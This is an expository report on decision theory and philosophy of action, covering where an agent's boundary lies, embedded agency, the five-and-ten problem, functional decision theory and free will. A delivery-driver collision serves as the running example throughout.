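# Decisions without a fixed agent: where an agent ends and how far responsibility for its actions reaches

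## Agents, environments and what "agentless" means

Decision theory studies how choices depend on what the chooser wants and believes, and which choices count as rational. Philosophy of action studies what separates something a person does from something that merely happens to them. Both fields usually start from an agent, meaning whatever is credited with choosing among options, and treat everything else that affects the result as the agent's environment. Many purposes don't require an exact boundary between the two. In chess, for example, the player is the agent, and the board and the opponent are the environment. But deciding whether a driver's foot is part of the agent or part of the environment does require an exact boundary.

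This report uses one invented case throughout. A delivery driver who is behind on a quota approaches a crossing, thinks "I can make it", brakes late and hits a cyclist. No other facts are given, including whether the driver could see the cyclist or how strictly the employer enforces the quota. Anyone whose argument depends on such a detail has to add it.

### The standard decision problem

A decision problem has acts, states and outcomes. In her introductory chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The acts are living on the boat and staying in her home town. The states are conditions outside her control that matter to the choice, in this case whether the boat is seaworthy. Each combination of an act and a state yields an outcome, so the problem fits into a table with a row for each act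 and a column for each state.

To compare the rows, the agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and each state a probability. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. Thoma supposes even odds that the boat is sound, a utility of 200 for a year without storm damage, 20 for a year with it and 100 for life at home. The expected utility of the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for life at home, so she should go.

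The driver's table has the same structure. The acts are braking at once and carrying on, and the states are a cyclist entering the crossing and the crossing staying clear. Suppose that braking loses 1 unit of utility through delay and a collision loses 1,000. Carrying on is then the better act only if the driver puts the chance of a cyclist below 1 in 1,000. In these terms, "I can make it" is an estimate of that chance, and probably an inaccurate one.

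The states are by definition what the agent does not control, so the table already contains a boundary between the agent and its environment. Labelling a row "brake at once" assumes that the driver's foot will press the pedal. If the foot might slip, slipping becomes one of the states, and the act must be narrowed to something the driver does control.

The table is also very coarse. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose version of the theory became standard, wanted the states to include everything that might be relevant to the agent. Thoma calls her own two-by-two table "hopelessly underspecified" by that standard, since she also cares about money. Real people use smaller tables, and according to Thoma, the decision theorist James Joyce thinks this is rational as long as they have good reason to believe the full table would give the same answer.

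Expected utility can also be a standard for judging acts even if no one uses it as a method for choosing them. Thoma notes that an act can be rational even if the agent never calculated anything. So we can use the theory to rate the driver's choice without assuming that there is a calculation, or anything that calculates, in the driver's head.

### The interface and its symmetry

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, have a working rule for separating an agent from its environment. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) states it, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, however much the agent knows about it. The boundary is the limit of the agent's control, which need not match the surface of a robot or an animal.

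Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a definition with almost nothing in it. An interface is a pair of finite sets, a set A of actions and a set O of observations, each with at least two members. A history is a sequence in which actions and observations alternate. Then:

- an agent is a function from histories ending in an observation to probabilities over A;
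- an environment is a function from histories ending in an action to probabilities over O.

For the driver, A might be {brake, carry on} and O might be {clear, cyclist}. One history is (clear, carry on, clear, carry on, cyclist). The agent function, also called a policy, takes that history and returns, say, a probability of 0.9 for braking. The environment function takes a history ending in "carry on" and returns the probability that a cyclist comes into view next. Neither definition includes a body, a goal or a mind.

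Neither one settles which side is the agent and which is the environment. If A and O trade places, every agent becomes an environment and every environment an agent. An environment responds to histories ending in a member of A with probabilities over O. Once the members of A are called observations and the members of O are called actions, it responds to histories ending in an observation with probabilities over actions, which is the definition of an agent. A driver and the street respond to each other, and whoever writes the model decides which of them to call the agent.

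Abel and colleagues use "empowerment" for how far an agent can influence what it later observes, and "plasticity" for how far its observations can influence it. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the reverse. They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. Because of the equality, an environment meets that condition whenever the agent facing it does, so the street would count as an agent along with the driver. Distinguishing an agent from its environment therefore takes something beyond two-way influence, perhaps a goal.

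### Where the driver might end

An interface can sit at many points in the driver's case. From the inside outwards, the candidates are these.

| Boundary drawn around | What then counts as the action |
|---|---|
| The thought | The effect of "I can make it" on the rest of the brain |
| The brain | A signal leaving for the leg |
| The nerves | The signal's arrival at the muscle |
| The leg muscles | A pull on the bones of the leg and foot |
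| The skin | The foot's pressure on the pedal |
| The van | The van's slowing, too late |
| The employer | A round of deliveries |

The brain, nerves, muscles and skin form nested boundaries around the same person. The other entries fit this pattern less neatly. A thought has no obvious edge in space, the van is a machine, and the employer includes other people, among them whoever set the quota.

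Whether something belongs to an agent or to its environment depends on where the line between them is drawn. Worn brake pads would be part of the environment if the agent is the driver and ends at the skin, but part of the agent if the agent is driver and van together. The driver receives the quota as an observation, but the quota is internal if the line is drawn around the employer. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a paper on computational models of agents, says that a person's environment starts where the person leaves off, "at my skin, perhaps", and has no clear end, since distant circumstances can have consequences by telephone. A manager phoning from across town would be in the driver's environment, just as the cyclist is.

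### Three meanings of "agentless"

People who want to describe decisions without an agent may be denying quite different things. Short names help to keep them apart.

**No fixed boundary.** On this view there are agents, but no single correct place to draw the line around one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a step in machine learning that processes the input before a program learns from it. An analyst can treat that step as part of the program or part of its environment. Many algorithms behave the same either way, although some quantities used to analyse them differ.

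"Agentless" can mean that there is **no separate agent**, no agent standing outside the world and acting on it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy's action is "just another fact about the environment". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, is an earlier, related approach.

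**No decider** is a claim about what produces behaviour. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the psychologist Thomas James argues that neural mechanisms cause both decisions and actions. The two are therefore correlated, and decisions only appear to cause actions. He limits the argument to the simple choices studied in laboratories and leaves out long stretches of reasoning. He also rejects the idea of a "little man" in the head, a central controller that issues commands. *We do not have a decider in our brain*, Indiana University's account of his work, makes clear that decisions still exist on this view.

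Each claim can be true without the others. Jiang's program has a complete agent and a complete environment wherever the analyst draws the boundary, so one can give up the fixed boundary and keep the separate agent. Emmy could be a robot in a sealed steel case, with an undisputed boundary, and still be part of the world she reasons about. James's argument does not change how good a boundary the skin is. A person who holds that deciding is a brain event that moves the leg, and that this event is one more fact about the world, accepts "no separate agent" but rejects "no decider".

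"No decider" covers more than one position. On the standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets it out, an intentional action is an event caused in the right way by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher David Velleman objects that this theory leaves out the agent. A person can disown the desire that moves them, and in that case the person doesn't take part just because the desire causes the movement. He looks for a mental attitude that nobody can disown and that could play the agent's role, and he settles on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele, who defends the standard theory, replies that no desire could be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide. He holds that the agent is simply the human being who acts, and that someone who disowns a motive still takes part, though defectively.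 Mele's reply seems right as far as it goes, because listing a driver's mental states in an explanation doesn't remove the driver. But it doesn't answer James, who doubts that the decision is one of the causes at all.

### Causes, interventions and blame

Claims like James's need a way of saying what would follow if one link in a chain were different. A causal model provides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes such a model as a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. An arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. A small model of the driver's case looks like this:

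behind on quota → "I can make it" → late braking → collision ← cyclist on the crossing

Each variable is 1 if what it stands for is true and 0 if not. The equations are Thought = Behind, Late braking = Thought, and Collision = Late braking × Cyclist. When the driver is behind and a cyclist is on the crossing, every variable is 1.

An intervention sets one variable from outside by replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, where the flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Somebody who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame whatever the knob's position. Intervening on the driver's thought means replacing Thought = Behind with Thought = 0. The driver then brakes in time and avoids the collision, but is still behind on the quota. Changes travel only forwards along the arrows, so on this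 way of reasoning it would be a mistake to argue that without the thought the driver must have been on schedule.

The arrows are assumptions, and they depend on which variables the modeller has chosen. If the modeller adds nerves and leg muscles, the single arrow from thought to braking becomes a chain. On James's view, there should be no arrow from the thought to the braking, and a neural mechanism would have a separate arrow to each. Both diagrams fit a driver who has the thought and then brakes late, but they differ in what would happen if the thought alone were deleted. In James's diagram, the driver would still brake late.

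The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reproduces the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. When two distinct events both occurred, the later one causally depends on the earlier if it would not have occurred without the earlier. The events must be distinct because one event can depend on another without being caused by it. You would not have said "Hello" loudly if you had not said "Hello", but neither caused the other, since they are not separate events. The same caution applies to a thought and the brain activity it may be part of.

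Dependence is enough for causation, but causation can occur without it. In Lewis's case, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees this and holds back, but would have fired otherwise. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, yet she plainly caused it. Lewis's remedy is to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet's flight depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then the second assassin has already held back.

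Causal responsibility is the part something played in bringing about an outcome. Moral responsibility requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the examples of a young child, who can cause an outcome without having the capacities that blame presupposes, and an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Despite causing the explosion, the adult may not be to blame for it. In the driver's diagram, the quota, the thought, the late braking and the cyclist's presence are all causes of the collision. Nobody would blame the cyclist merely for being on the crossing. A quota cannot deserve blame, though the person who set it might. Whether the driver deserves blame depends partly on what they could have seen and had reason to expect, and the diagram has no variable for either.

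## Modelling a choice without a separate agent

A decision table separates the agent from the world before any calculation begins. Jeffrey's theory drops that separation, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how a program could choose without it. A third approach treats choosing as a kind of discovery, and a fourth treats the decider as a computation that may run in more than one place. All four handle easy choices well. Their difficulties mostly concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a decision table shows in another row.

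### Acts as propositions

Savage defined an act as a function from states to consequences. "Carry on" is the function that yields a collision if a cyclist enters the crossing and a faster delivery if not. His proof requires the agent to rank every such function, including ones that nobody could perform. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post that compares Savage's theory with Jeffrey's, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. If the rankings meet certain conditions, Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities for the states and a utility for each consequence. The theory doesn't assign probabilities to acts, so it can represent the driver's belief that a cyclist is unlikely, but not the belief "I'll probably brake".

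Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, contains only propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. "A cyclist enters the crossing", "I brake" and "the van hits someone" all belong to one collection, and the agent has a credence, or degree of belief, in each. The expected utility of a proposition X is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O | X)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and Cr(O | X) is the agent's credence in that outcome on the supposition that X is true. Roughly, EU(X) is how good the agent would expect things to be on learning X.

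Suppose a driver thinks the chance of a cyclist is 1 in 500 whatever the driver does, and estimates from past behaviour a 90% chance that he or she will brake. With the same utilities as before, −1 for the delay and −1,000 for a collision, the formula gives these values.

| Proposition | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| I brake at once | −1 |
| I carry on | −1,000 × 1/500 = −2 |
| I either brake or carry on | 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × −2 = −1.1 |
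| No cyclist enters the crossing | 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9 |

The third value is an average of the first two, weighted by credence. This averaging is the central rule of Jeffrey's system.

The fourth proposition has the highest value, but the driver cannot make it true. The credences and utilities don't capture this difference between it and "I brake", so somebody has to list the options separately. Philosophers disagree about what belongs on that list.

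Jeffrey's theory lets agents think about themselves in the same terms as everything else, and nobody has to rank impossible acts. He thought its main virtue was that it uses no causal notions. But this creates a problem when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of cases, fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. If she takes her own smoking as a sign of the lesion, each percentage point it adds to her credence in the lesion lowers the expected value of smoking by $9,800. An increase of just over 0.1 percentage points is enough to put her off smoking, even though refraining would not remove the lesion.

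Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, calculated using Cr(O | X), the agent's credence in outcome O given option X. In the smoking lesion case, it recommends against smoking. Causal decision theory replaces Cr(O | X) with the agent's credence in O if she intervened to make X true. The intervention removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so the theory recommends smoking. *Subjective Naturalism* treats both as rules that a person can apply within Jeffrey's framework. That seems right, but someone who uses the causal rule has to say which variables are open to intervention, and that brings back a distinction between acts and everything else.

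Jeffrey's formula also requires nonzero credence in X. If the driver is certain of carrying on, the credence in any outcome given braking is zero divided by zero. In a reply below the post, *Subjective Naturalism* defends this feature with an example of two rooms, one of which contains $100. A person who enters the wrong room thinks "I should have chosen the other one". On this account, the thought is useful as a lesson about which room to pick next time. A driver who will reach another crossing tomorrow can use such a lesson, but it doesn't help with today's crossing.

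### The five-and-ten problem

The usual method of choosing takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Alexei, the video-game player, has such a function because the game responds to any sequence of button presses he might enter. Emmy doesn't, because she is part of her world and takes only one action in it. Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for that action to be better than others that never happen.

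Modelling a choice without a separate agent can go badly wrong, as the following example shows. An agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent and its universe are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's source code. The universe returns the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it runs out of time, it takes the $10 by default.

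If the agent searches long enough for proofs, it always takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would yield $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The universe then returns $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In the logic it uses, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
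4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can go through this reasoning too, so it can prove that conditional.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a conditional a spurious proof. The agent doesn't learn of its mistake from experience either, because it never takes the $10.

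Part of the problem is the lopsided rule, under which the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Suppose instead that the agent searches for proofs about what the two bills yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the better bill according to the first proof it finds. It then takes the $10, because there is a very short proof that doing so yields $10. But this depends on the universe being simple. If a programmer substitutes a universe that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the sensible proof becomes longer while the spurious one barely changes, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

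Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem remains even if, as is often suggested, a real agent is never completely certain what it will do. An agent 95% sure of being in the problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Uncertainty can also make the agent consider the wrong alternative. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore takes "if I went right" to mean "if I were broken", and keeps left because it expects other things to go wrong if it is broken. A more promising remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally, so that it learns from many similar games what each action leads to. For the delivery driver, that would mean sometimes carrying on at random, which risks causing collisions in order to learn about them.

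Researchers who study idealised learning agents face the same difficulty. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct repair, which is to model actions and observations together, as products of the same rules. According to the paper, people usually assume that this fails but haven't proved it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions along with what they will observe, so what an agent does becomes evidence about other agents like it. Such agents reason as evidential decision theory recommends, so the lesion case is a problem for them too.

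### Deciding as finding out which world is actual

Embedded agents have trouble with conditionals about actions they don't take. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post by shminux on the forum LessWrong, tries to avoid those conditionals. In this view, people are automata, perhaps with some randomness, and what feels like choosing is learning which possible world is the actual one. The post compares a person to a passenger turning a steering wheel that isn't attached to anything. To analyse a decision problem, one lists the worlds that fit its description and compares what the person does and receives in each.

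This works well for Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if she predicted the agent would take that box and leave the second, which contains $1,000. If the predictor is perfect, there are two possible worlds. In one, the agent takes only the first box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, the agent takes both and gets $1,000. Each world is a complete history in which the agent does one thing, so there's no need to ask what an agent who takes one box would have got by taking both.

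The method does less well on the absent-minded driver problem, which is unrelated to the delivery driver example. At the first junction, X, the absent-minded driver can exit to A, worth 0, or continue to Y. At Y, the driver can exit to B, worth 4, or continue to C, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the junctions apart or remember having passed one.

Suppose the driver plans in advance to continue with probability p at any junction. The driver then reaches A with probability 1 − p, B with probability p(1 − p) and C with probability p². The expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which has a maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3. Always continuing would yield 1, and always exiting 0.

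The post lists three worlds, A, B and C, and treats the driver's behaviour as showing which one is actual. It says a driver who follows causal decision theory would turn off at once and end up at A. This describes a single trip adequately but doesn't help much with planning one. B has the highest payoff, but no fixed habit leads there, because a driver who always exits at Y also exits at X. Even the best plan gives only a 2/9 chance of reaching B. To find that plan, one has to list kinds of driver, one for each value of p, and work out how often each kind ends up at A, B and C. The method allows this, but the description of the problem doesn't supply the list.

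Several readers raised this point in the comments, and one offered two hard cases. In the first, a predictor who doesn't yet know the 1,000th digit of pi works out whether you would pay if it were odd. If the digit turns out to be even, the predictor rewards those who would have paid. You learn that the digit is odd, and the predictor asks for the money. The argument for paying depends on the reward you would have received if the digit were even, but a world with a different 1,000th digit of pi is mathematically impossible. You could try to reason as an earlier self who didn't know the digit. That self would have to be clever enough to analyse the problem but never work out the digit, and nobody has a general account of how to reason this way.

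Shminux replied that the person who refuses to pay lives in the world with higher utility, and that the digit makes no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the post's treatment of a blackmail letter that only some householders receive. There, the calculation includes worlds where the letter never arrives, even though the person deciding already has it. In the reply, Shminux doesn't explain why such worlds should count in one case but not the other.

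The commenter's second case is a game in which two players each pick 0 or 1, written x₁ and x₂. The first receives 9x₂ − x₁ and the second receives 10x₁ − x₂. If both pick 1, they get 8 and 9, and if both pick 0, they get nothing. But each player gets 1 more by picking 0, whatever the other does. Suppose both players decide by listing worlds. To learn which worlds are possible, the first has to work out what the second will do, which depends on what the second works out about the first, so the reasoning never ends.

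The reply was that listing the four possible worlds is not the same as simulating, and that an observer learns more about which world is actual by learning about the players. It also pointed to a world in which the players randomise and each is indifferent to the other's decision, and called this the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. This is wrong for this game. Picking 0 is always better for each player, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0 without randomising.

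When the commenter asked how such players would decide, shminux answered that he was not proposing a decision theory, only observing which worlds have what utility for a given observer. This avoids the infinite regress, but it gives up a lot, including any advice on how to decide. Another reader pointed out that, in the post, the twins in a different problem cooperate if they are smart, "at least after reading this post", which sounds like advice. Others objected to the passenger comparison. In the ordinary sense of the word, people decide things all the time, and their decisions usually affect what happens. Investigators also ask what a driverless car detected and decided before it crashed.

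### The decider as a computation

Updateless decision theory and functional decision theory still offer advice, but to a different recipient. In both, the choice is of a general rule or the output of a computation rather than a single bodily movement at a single moment.

A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the updateless part most clearly. An agent is dying in the desert, and a motorist will drive her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The motorist catches lies 99% of the time. Once the agent is safe, paying gains her nothing. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, evaluates the rule she follows from her position before she learned how things would turn out. If the motorist always believes an honest promise, a rule of paying costs $1,000. A rule of promising and then not paying has an expected loss of $990,000, because the motorist leaves her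 in the desert 99% of the time and her death counts as a loss of $1,000,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory treats the decider as a mathematical function that a brain or a machine may carry out. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms know that they reason in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

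A causal decision theorist treats what the twin does as already settled. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000q, and defecting is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which comes to 1,000,000q + 1,000. Defecting is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of q. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as a sign of what the twin will do. Let r be the agent's credence that the twin makes the same choice. Cooperating has an expected value of 1,000,000r, and defecting has an expected value of 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r). Cooperating has the higher expected value once r exceeds 0.5005, so even a weak resemblance between the agent and the twin is enough to favour it.

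Under functional decision theory, the agent asks what follows if her decision function returns "cooperate". Both twins run this function, so both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", each gets $1,000. Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating here, but under functional decision theory a mere correlation wouldn't be enough to support that answer. In the lesion case, the lesion doesn't run the agent's decision function, so its presence doesn't depend on what the function returns, and she can smoke.

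This approach treats two bodies that never communicate as a single decider. Demski and Garrabrant note that whether someone controls both copies or just one depends on where the line around "yourself" is drawn. Under the theory, that line goes around every process that runs the same function, but which processes those are depends on how precisely the function is described. Two drivers from the same depot might both carry on when they are behind and the gap looks long enough. Described like that, they run the same function. If one requires a gap of three seconds and the other accepts two and a half, a more precise description gives them different functions. Similarly, a driver who misjudges a gap may be running the right function badly or a slightly different function perfectly. Critics object that no physical fact settles such questions. If they are right, no fact settles how many people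 the driver is deciding for.

John Wentworth's post *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* suggests a way to decide where an agent ends that relies less on interpretation. Calling some running code an agent is an abstraction, because it replaces the details with a summary such as "the output maximises this objective, given this input". Wentworth counts an abstraction as valid if the details inside separate components are statistically independent once the summaries are known. Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, once they know each star's mass, position and momentum, knowing how gas moves in one barely helps them predict how it moves in another.

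Two copies of a program fail this test if each is treated as a separate agent. Their inner workings match because they share source code, so the details of one reveal the details of the other even after the summaries are known. Drawing a single boundary around both copies and the source code solves that problem. The abstraction is invalidated by a systematic connection like this one, not by a chance resemblance, as Wentworth explained to a reader who asked about two identical stars.

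Wentworth admits to "huge glaring holes" in the proposal. The result of the twins' game depends on what they do, so it's unclear why they should care whether their inner workings match. Two programs might also come to compute the same function by entirely separate routes. Under Wentworth's test they would still be two agents, while functional decision theory would treat them as one decider. So the proposal replaces the question about functions with one that data could help settle, but it doesn't always give the answer that functional decision theory needs. For the two depot drivers, their shared training would matter much more than a half-second difference in how they judge gaps.

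### Does decision theory need free agents?

In the discussion paper *Decision theory presupposes free will* (2024), the philosopher Christian List argues from four premises that every version of decision theory needs free agents. He takes free will to require intentional agency, real alternatives to choose from, and control of one's actions by one's mental states. The paper defends the first two and leaves control to his other work.

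1. We can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well.
2. We can do so only by understanding people as agents who make choices.
3. Understanding people in that way relies on the postulate that they have free will.
4. When good explanations cannot do without a postulate, we have provisional reasons to think it true.

List concludes that we have provisional reasons to believe in free will.

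Few people would reject the first premise, but the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa uses it to argue against List. Gilboa knows that he'll choose coffee over tea and that he won't jump out of the window. Rational people notice such regularities in themselves, so they consider possible worlds that they know to be impossible. Gilboa concludes that free will is an illusion, though one that rational choice requires. List replies that he never drinks alcohol and that anyone who knows him can predict his order in a bar, yet he could still order a beer. His friends predict his order by showing that it makes sense given what he wants, which leaves the other drinks available, whereas astronomers predict an eclipse by showing that the laws of nature require it.

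In support of the second premise, List asks how anyone could explain voting, religious practice or consumer choices without mentioning beliefs and goals. Jeffrey's theory is consistent with this premise, since it describes a person in terms of beliefs and desires. The five-and-ten agent comes closer to being a counterexample, because we can use Löb's theorem to predict what it does from its code alone. But nobody has anything like the source code of a voter, so the premise holds as a claim about what the social sciences can do now.

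The approaches disagree mainly about the third premise. List argues that if only one option is ever possible, advice is either pointless or tells people to do what they can't. Decision theory would then aim to find out which apparent option is the only possible one, instead of which of several possible options is rational, and List doesn't see how a theory of rational choice could have that aim. Yet *Decisions are not about changing the world* adopts almost exactly that aim. The fact that some readers kept finding recommendations in the post gives List's view some support.

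He makes a similar case about predicting choices. Economists record which option a person takes from each menu, such as an apple from apple, banana and coconut, or a banana from banana and coconut. If the person could only ever have taken the apple, the menu is a list of things someone falsely believed were possible, and economists could no longer observe it without knowing people's beliefs. Defining an option as whatever somebody else would take in the same situation doesn't help. If Alice can only take the apple and Bob can only take the banana, it is hard to say how their situations are the same unless both fruits were available to both of them.

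Another way to understand a menu involves no false beliefs. The banana is on Alice's menu if she would get it by reaching for it. That can be true even if her brain state guarantees that she'll reach for the apple, and it is also true of Bob, so the two face the same menu. List would probably answer that this is the kind of weakened free will he set out to avoid. He may be right, but this definition is enough for advice and for recording choices, which is all that premise three requires. Its drawback is that it depends on what would happen if Alice reached for the banana, and the five-and-ten problem shows how hard such conditionals can be to evaluate for an agent reasoning about itself.

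On List's account, an option is possible at a point in a decision tree if a branch leads from that point to the option, which is compatible with deterministic physics. A commenter on *Decisions are not about changing the world* shows how. Suppose each exact physical state has one successor, and many physical states correspond to one psychological state. Two drivers in the same psychological state could then differ physically, so that one brakes and the other carries on. Both continuations are open at the psychological level, although the full physical facts determine which one each driver takes. Kokko, in *How to Amend Christian List’s Theory on Free Will*, argues that this still doesn't answer an old objection, that indeterminism is no more compatible with free will than determinism is. If everything in the driver's mind fits braking and carrying on equally well, which one happens seems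 to be luck.

List draws on physics to support premise four. Scientists believe in gravity and the Higgs boson because their best explanations need them, so he finds it inconsistent to accept those and reject free choice. But good explanations also rely on idealisations that nobody takes to be real, such as motion without friction. The two sides disagree about whether an open choice is more like gravity or more like the absence of friction, and its usefulness in explanations cannot settle that alone.

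Even if every premise holds, the agent doesn't have to stand outside the world. List compares agents to universities and economies, which are real and made of physical parts. His conclusion conflicts with shminux's view of people as passengers, but it's compatible with Emmy and with Jeffrey's theory.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Jeffrey's driver has a credence of 0.9 in braking. Some philosophers think this number has no place in the driver's deliberation. Isaac Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn defends a principle he first proposed in 1976, that a model of a decision must not contain probabilities for the acts under consideration.

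Spohn's main reason is economy, and the driver's figures support him. Braking is worth −1 and carrying on is worth −2, whether the credence in braking is 0.9 or 0.2. The credence affects only the values of the other two propositions, "I either brake or carry on" and "no cyclist enters the crossing", neither of which is an act to choose. Spohn says that no decision rule he has seen, including the evidential rule, uses probabilities for acts to determine which act is best.

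The obvious objection is that people constantly predict their own behaviour, usually from better evidence than anyone else has. Spohn agrees, and restricts the principle to the acts currently being decided. While planning a route, the driver can predict braking at the crossing and use the value of −1.1 to decide whether to go that way. At the crossing, any prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it. The restricted principle is much weaker than Levi's slogan suggests, because Spohn's deliberators could have credences about what they are about to do, even though they have no use for them.

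Spohn next infers that acts have no causes within the agent's model, so no arrows lead into them. An act can then be evidence only for its own effects. This gives causal decision theory, on which the agent with the possible lesion smokes and the twins defect. The inference needs a further theory that derives causes from probabilities. Spohn grants that people may contest that theory, and the twin case shows why they might. An evidential reasoner can leave out any credence that she will cooperate, as Spohn asks, and still use her credence that her twin will cooperate if she does.

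Spohn links all this to free will. Braking at the crossing has no cause from the driver's point of view, but it does from an observer's. He considers the objection that the driver's picture is just the observer's with some arrows deleted, which would make the observer's picture the real one. He answers that psychologists can't complete their picture without a theory of how people ought to reason, because they explain behaviour partly as success or failure at being rational. That is a good reason for psychologists to study rationality, but a weaker one for thinking that an act with causes is uncaused from any point of view.

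Daniel Herrmann's dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, takes a middle course between Levi's slogan and unrestricted self-prediction. It lets agents have probabilities for their own acts and uses them to define control. An agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives if her probabilities for them track how desirable they are. If the driver spots a cyclist near the kerb, braking becomes more desirable and the driver's credence in braking should go up. A clear crossing also becomes more desirable, but the driver's credence in it goes down. This difference separates "I brake" from "no cyclist enters the crossing", which Jeffrey's formula could not do. However, the definition only identifies what people take themselves to control, and they can be wrong. A wishful thinker who grows more confident of a clear road the more they need one would count as taking themselves to control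 the traffic.

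## Moving the boundary between brain, nerves, muscles and skin

How much a driver controls depends partly on how much of the body counts as the driver. A command to brake passes through nerves, muscles and a foot before the van slows, and an analyst can assign each of these to the agent or to the environment. The assignment can change which option was best and how far the driver's behaviour fell short of it, though it never changes what happens on the road.

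### The chain as composed functions

Each link in the chain takes something in and passes something on, so we can write it as a function.

- The brain, b, turns signals from the eyes into a command.
- The nerves, n, turn the command into a signal at the muscles.
- The muscles, m, turn that signal into a pull on the bones.
- The limb, l, turns the pull into pressure on the pedal.
- The world, w, turns the pressure into whatever happens next on the road.

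If o is the signal from the eyes, the result is w(l(m(n(b(o))))). Mathematicians write this chain as w∘l∘m∘n∘b, applied to o, and read it from right to left. Drawing a boundary means putting brackets around the part that counts as the agent.

| Boundary | Environment | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | w∘l∘m∘n | b |
| Nerves | w∘l∘m | n∘b |
| Muscles | w∘l | m∘n∘b |
| Skin | w | l∘m∘n∘b |

Composition is associative, so grouping doesn't affect the result, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). Moving the nerves from the environment to the agent moves a bracket without changing any function. The same applies to the input side. If the boundary is at the skin, the eyes belong to the agent, and it observes light instead of a nerve signal.

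Real links are unreliable, so each function should return probabilities, and composing two functions means summing over everything that could pass between them. Suppose that on seeing a cyclist the brain sends a brake command with probability 0.8, that the muscles turn the command into a hard press with probability 0.9, and that no hard press happens without a command. A hard press then follows the sight of a cyclist with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An analyst who ends the agent at the brain and one who includes the muscles predict the same collisions, but the first describes an agent that sends the command 80% of the time in an environment where a tenth of its commands fail, while the second describes an agent that presses hard 72% of the time.

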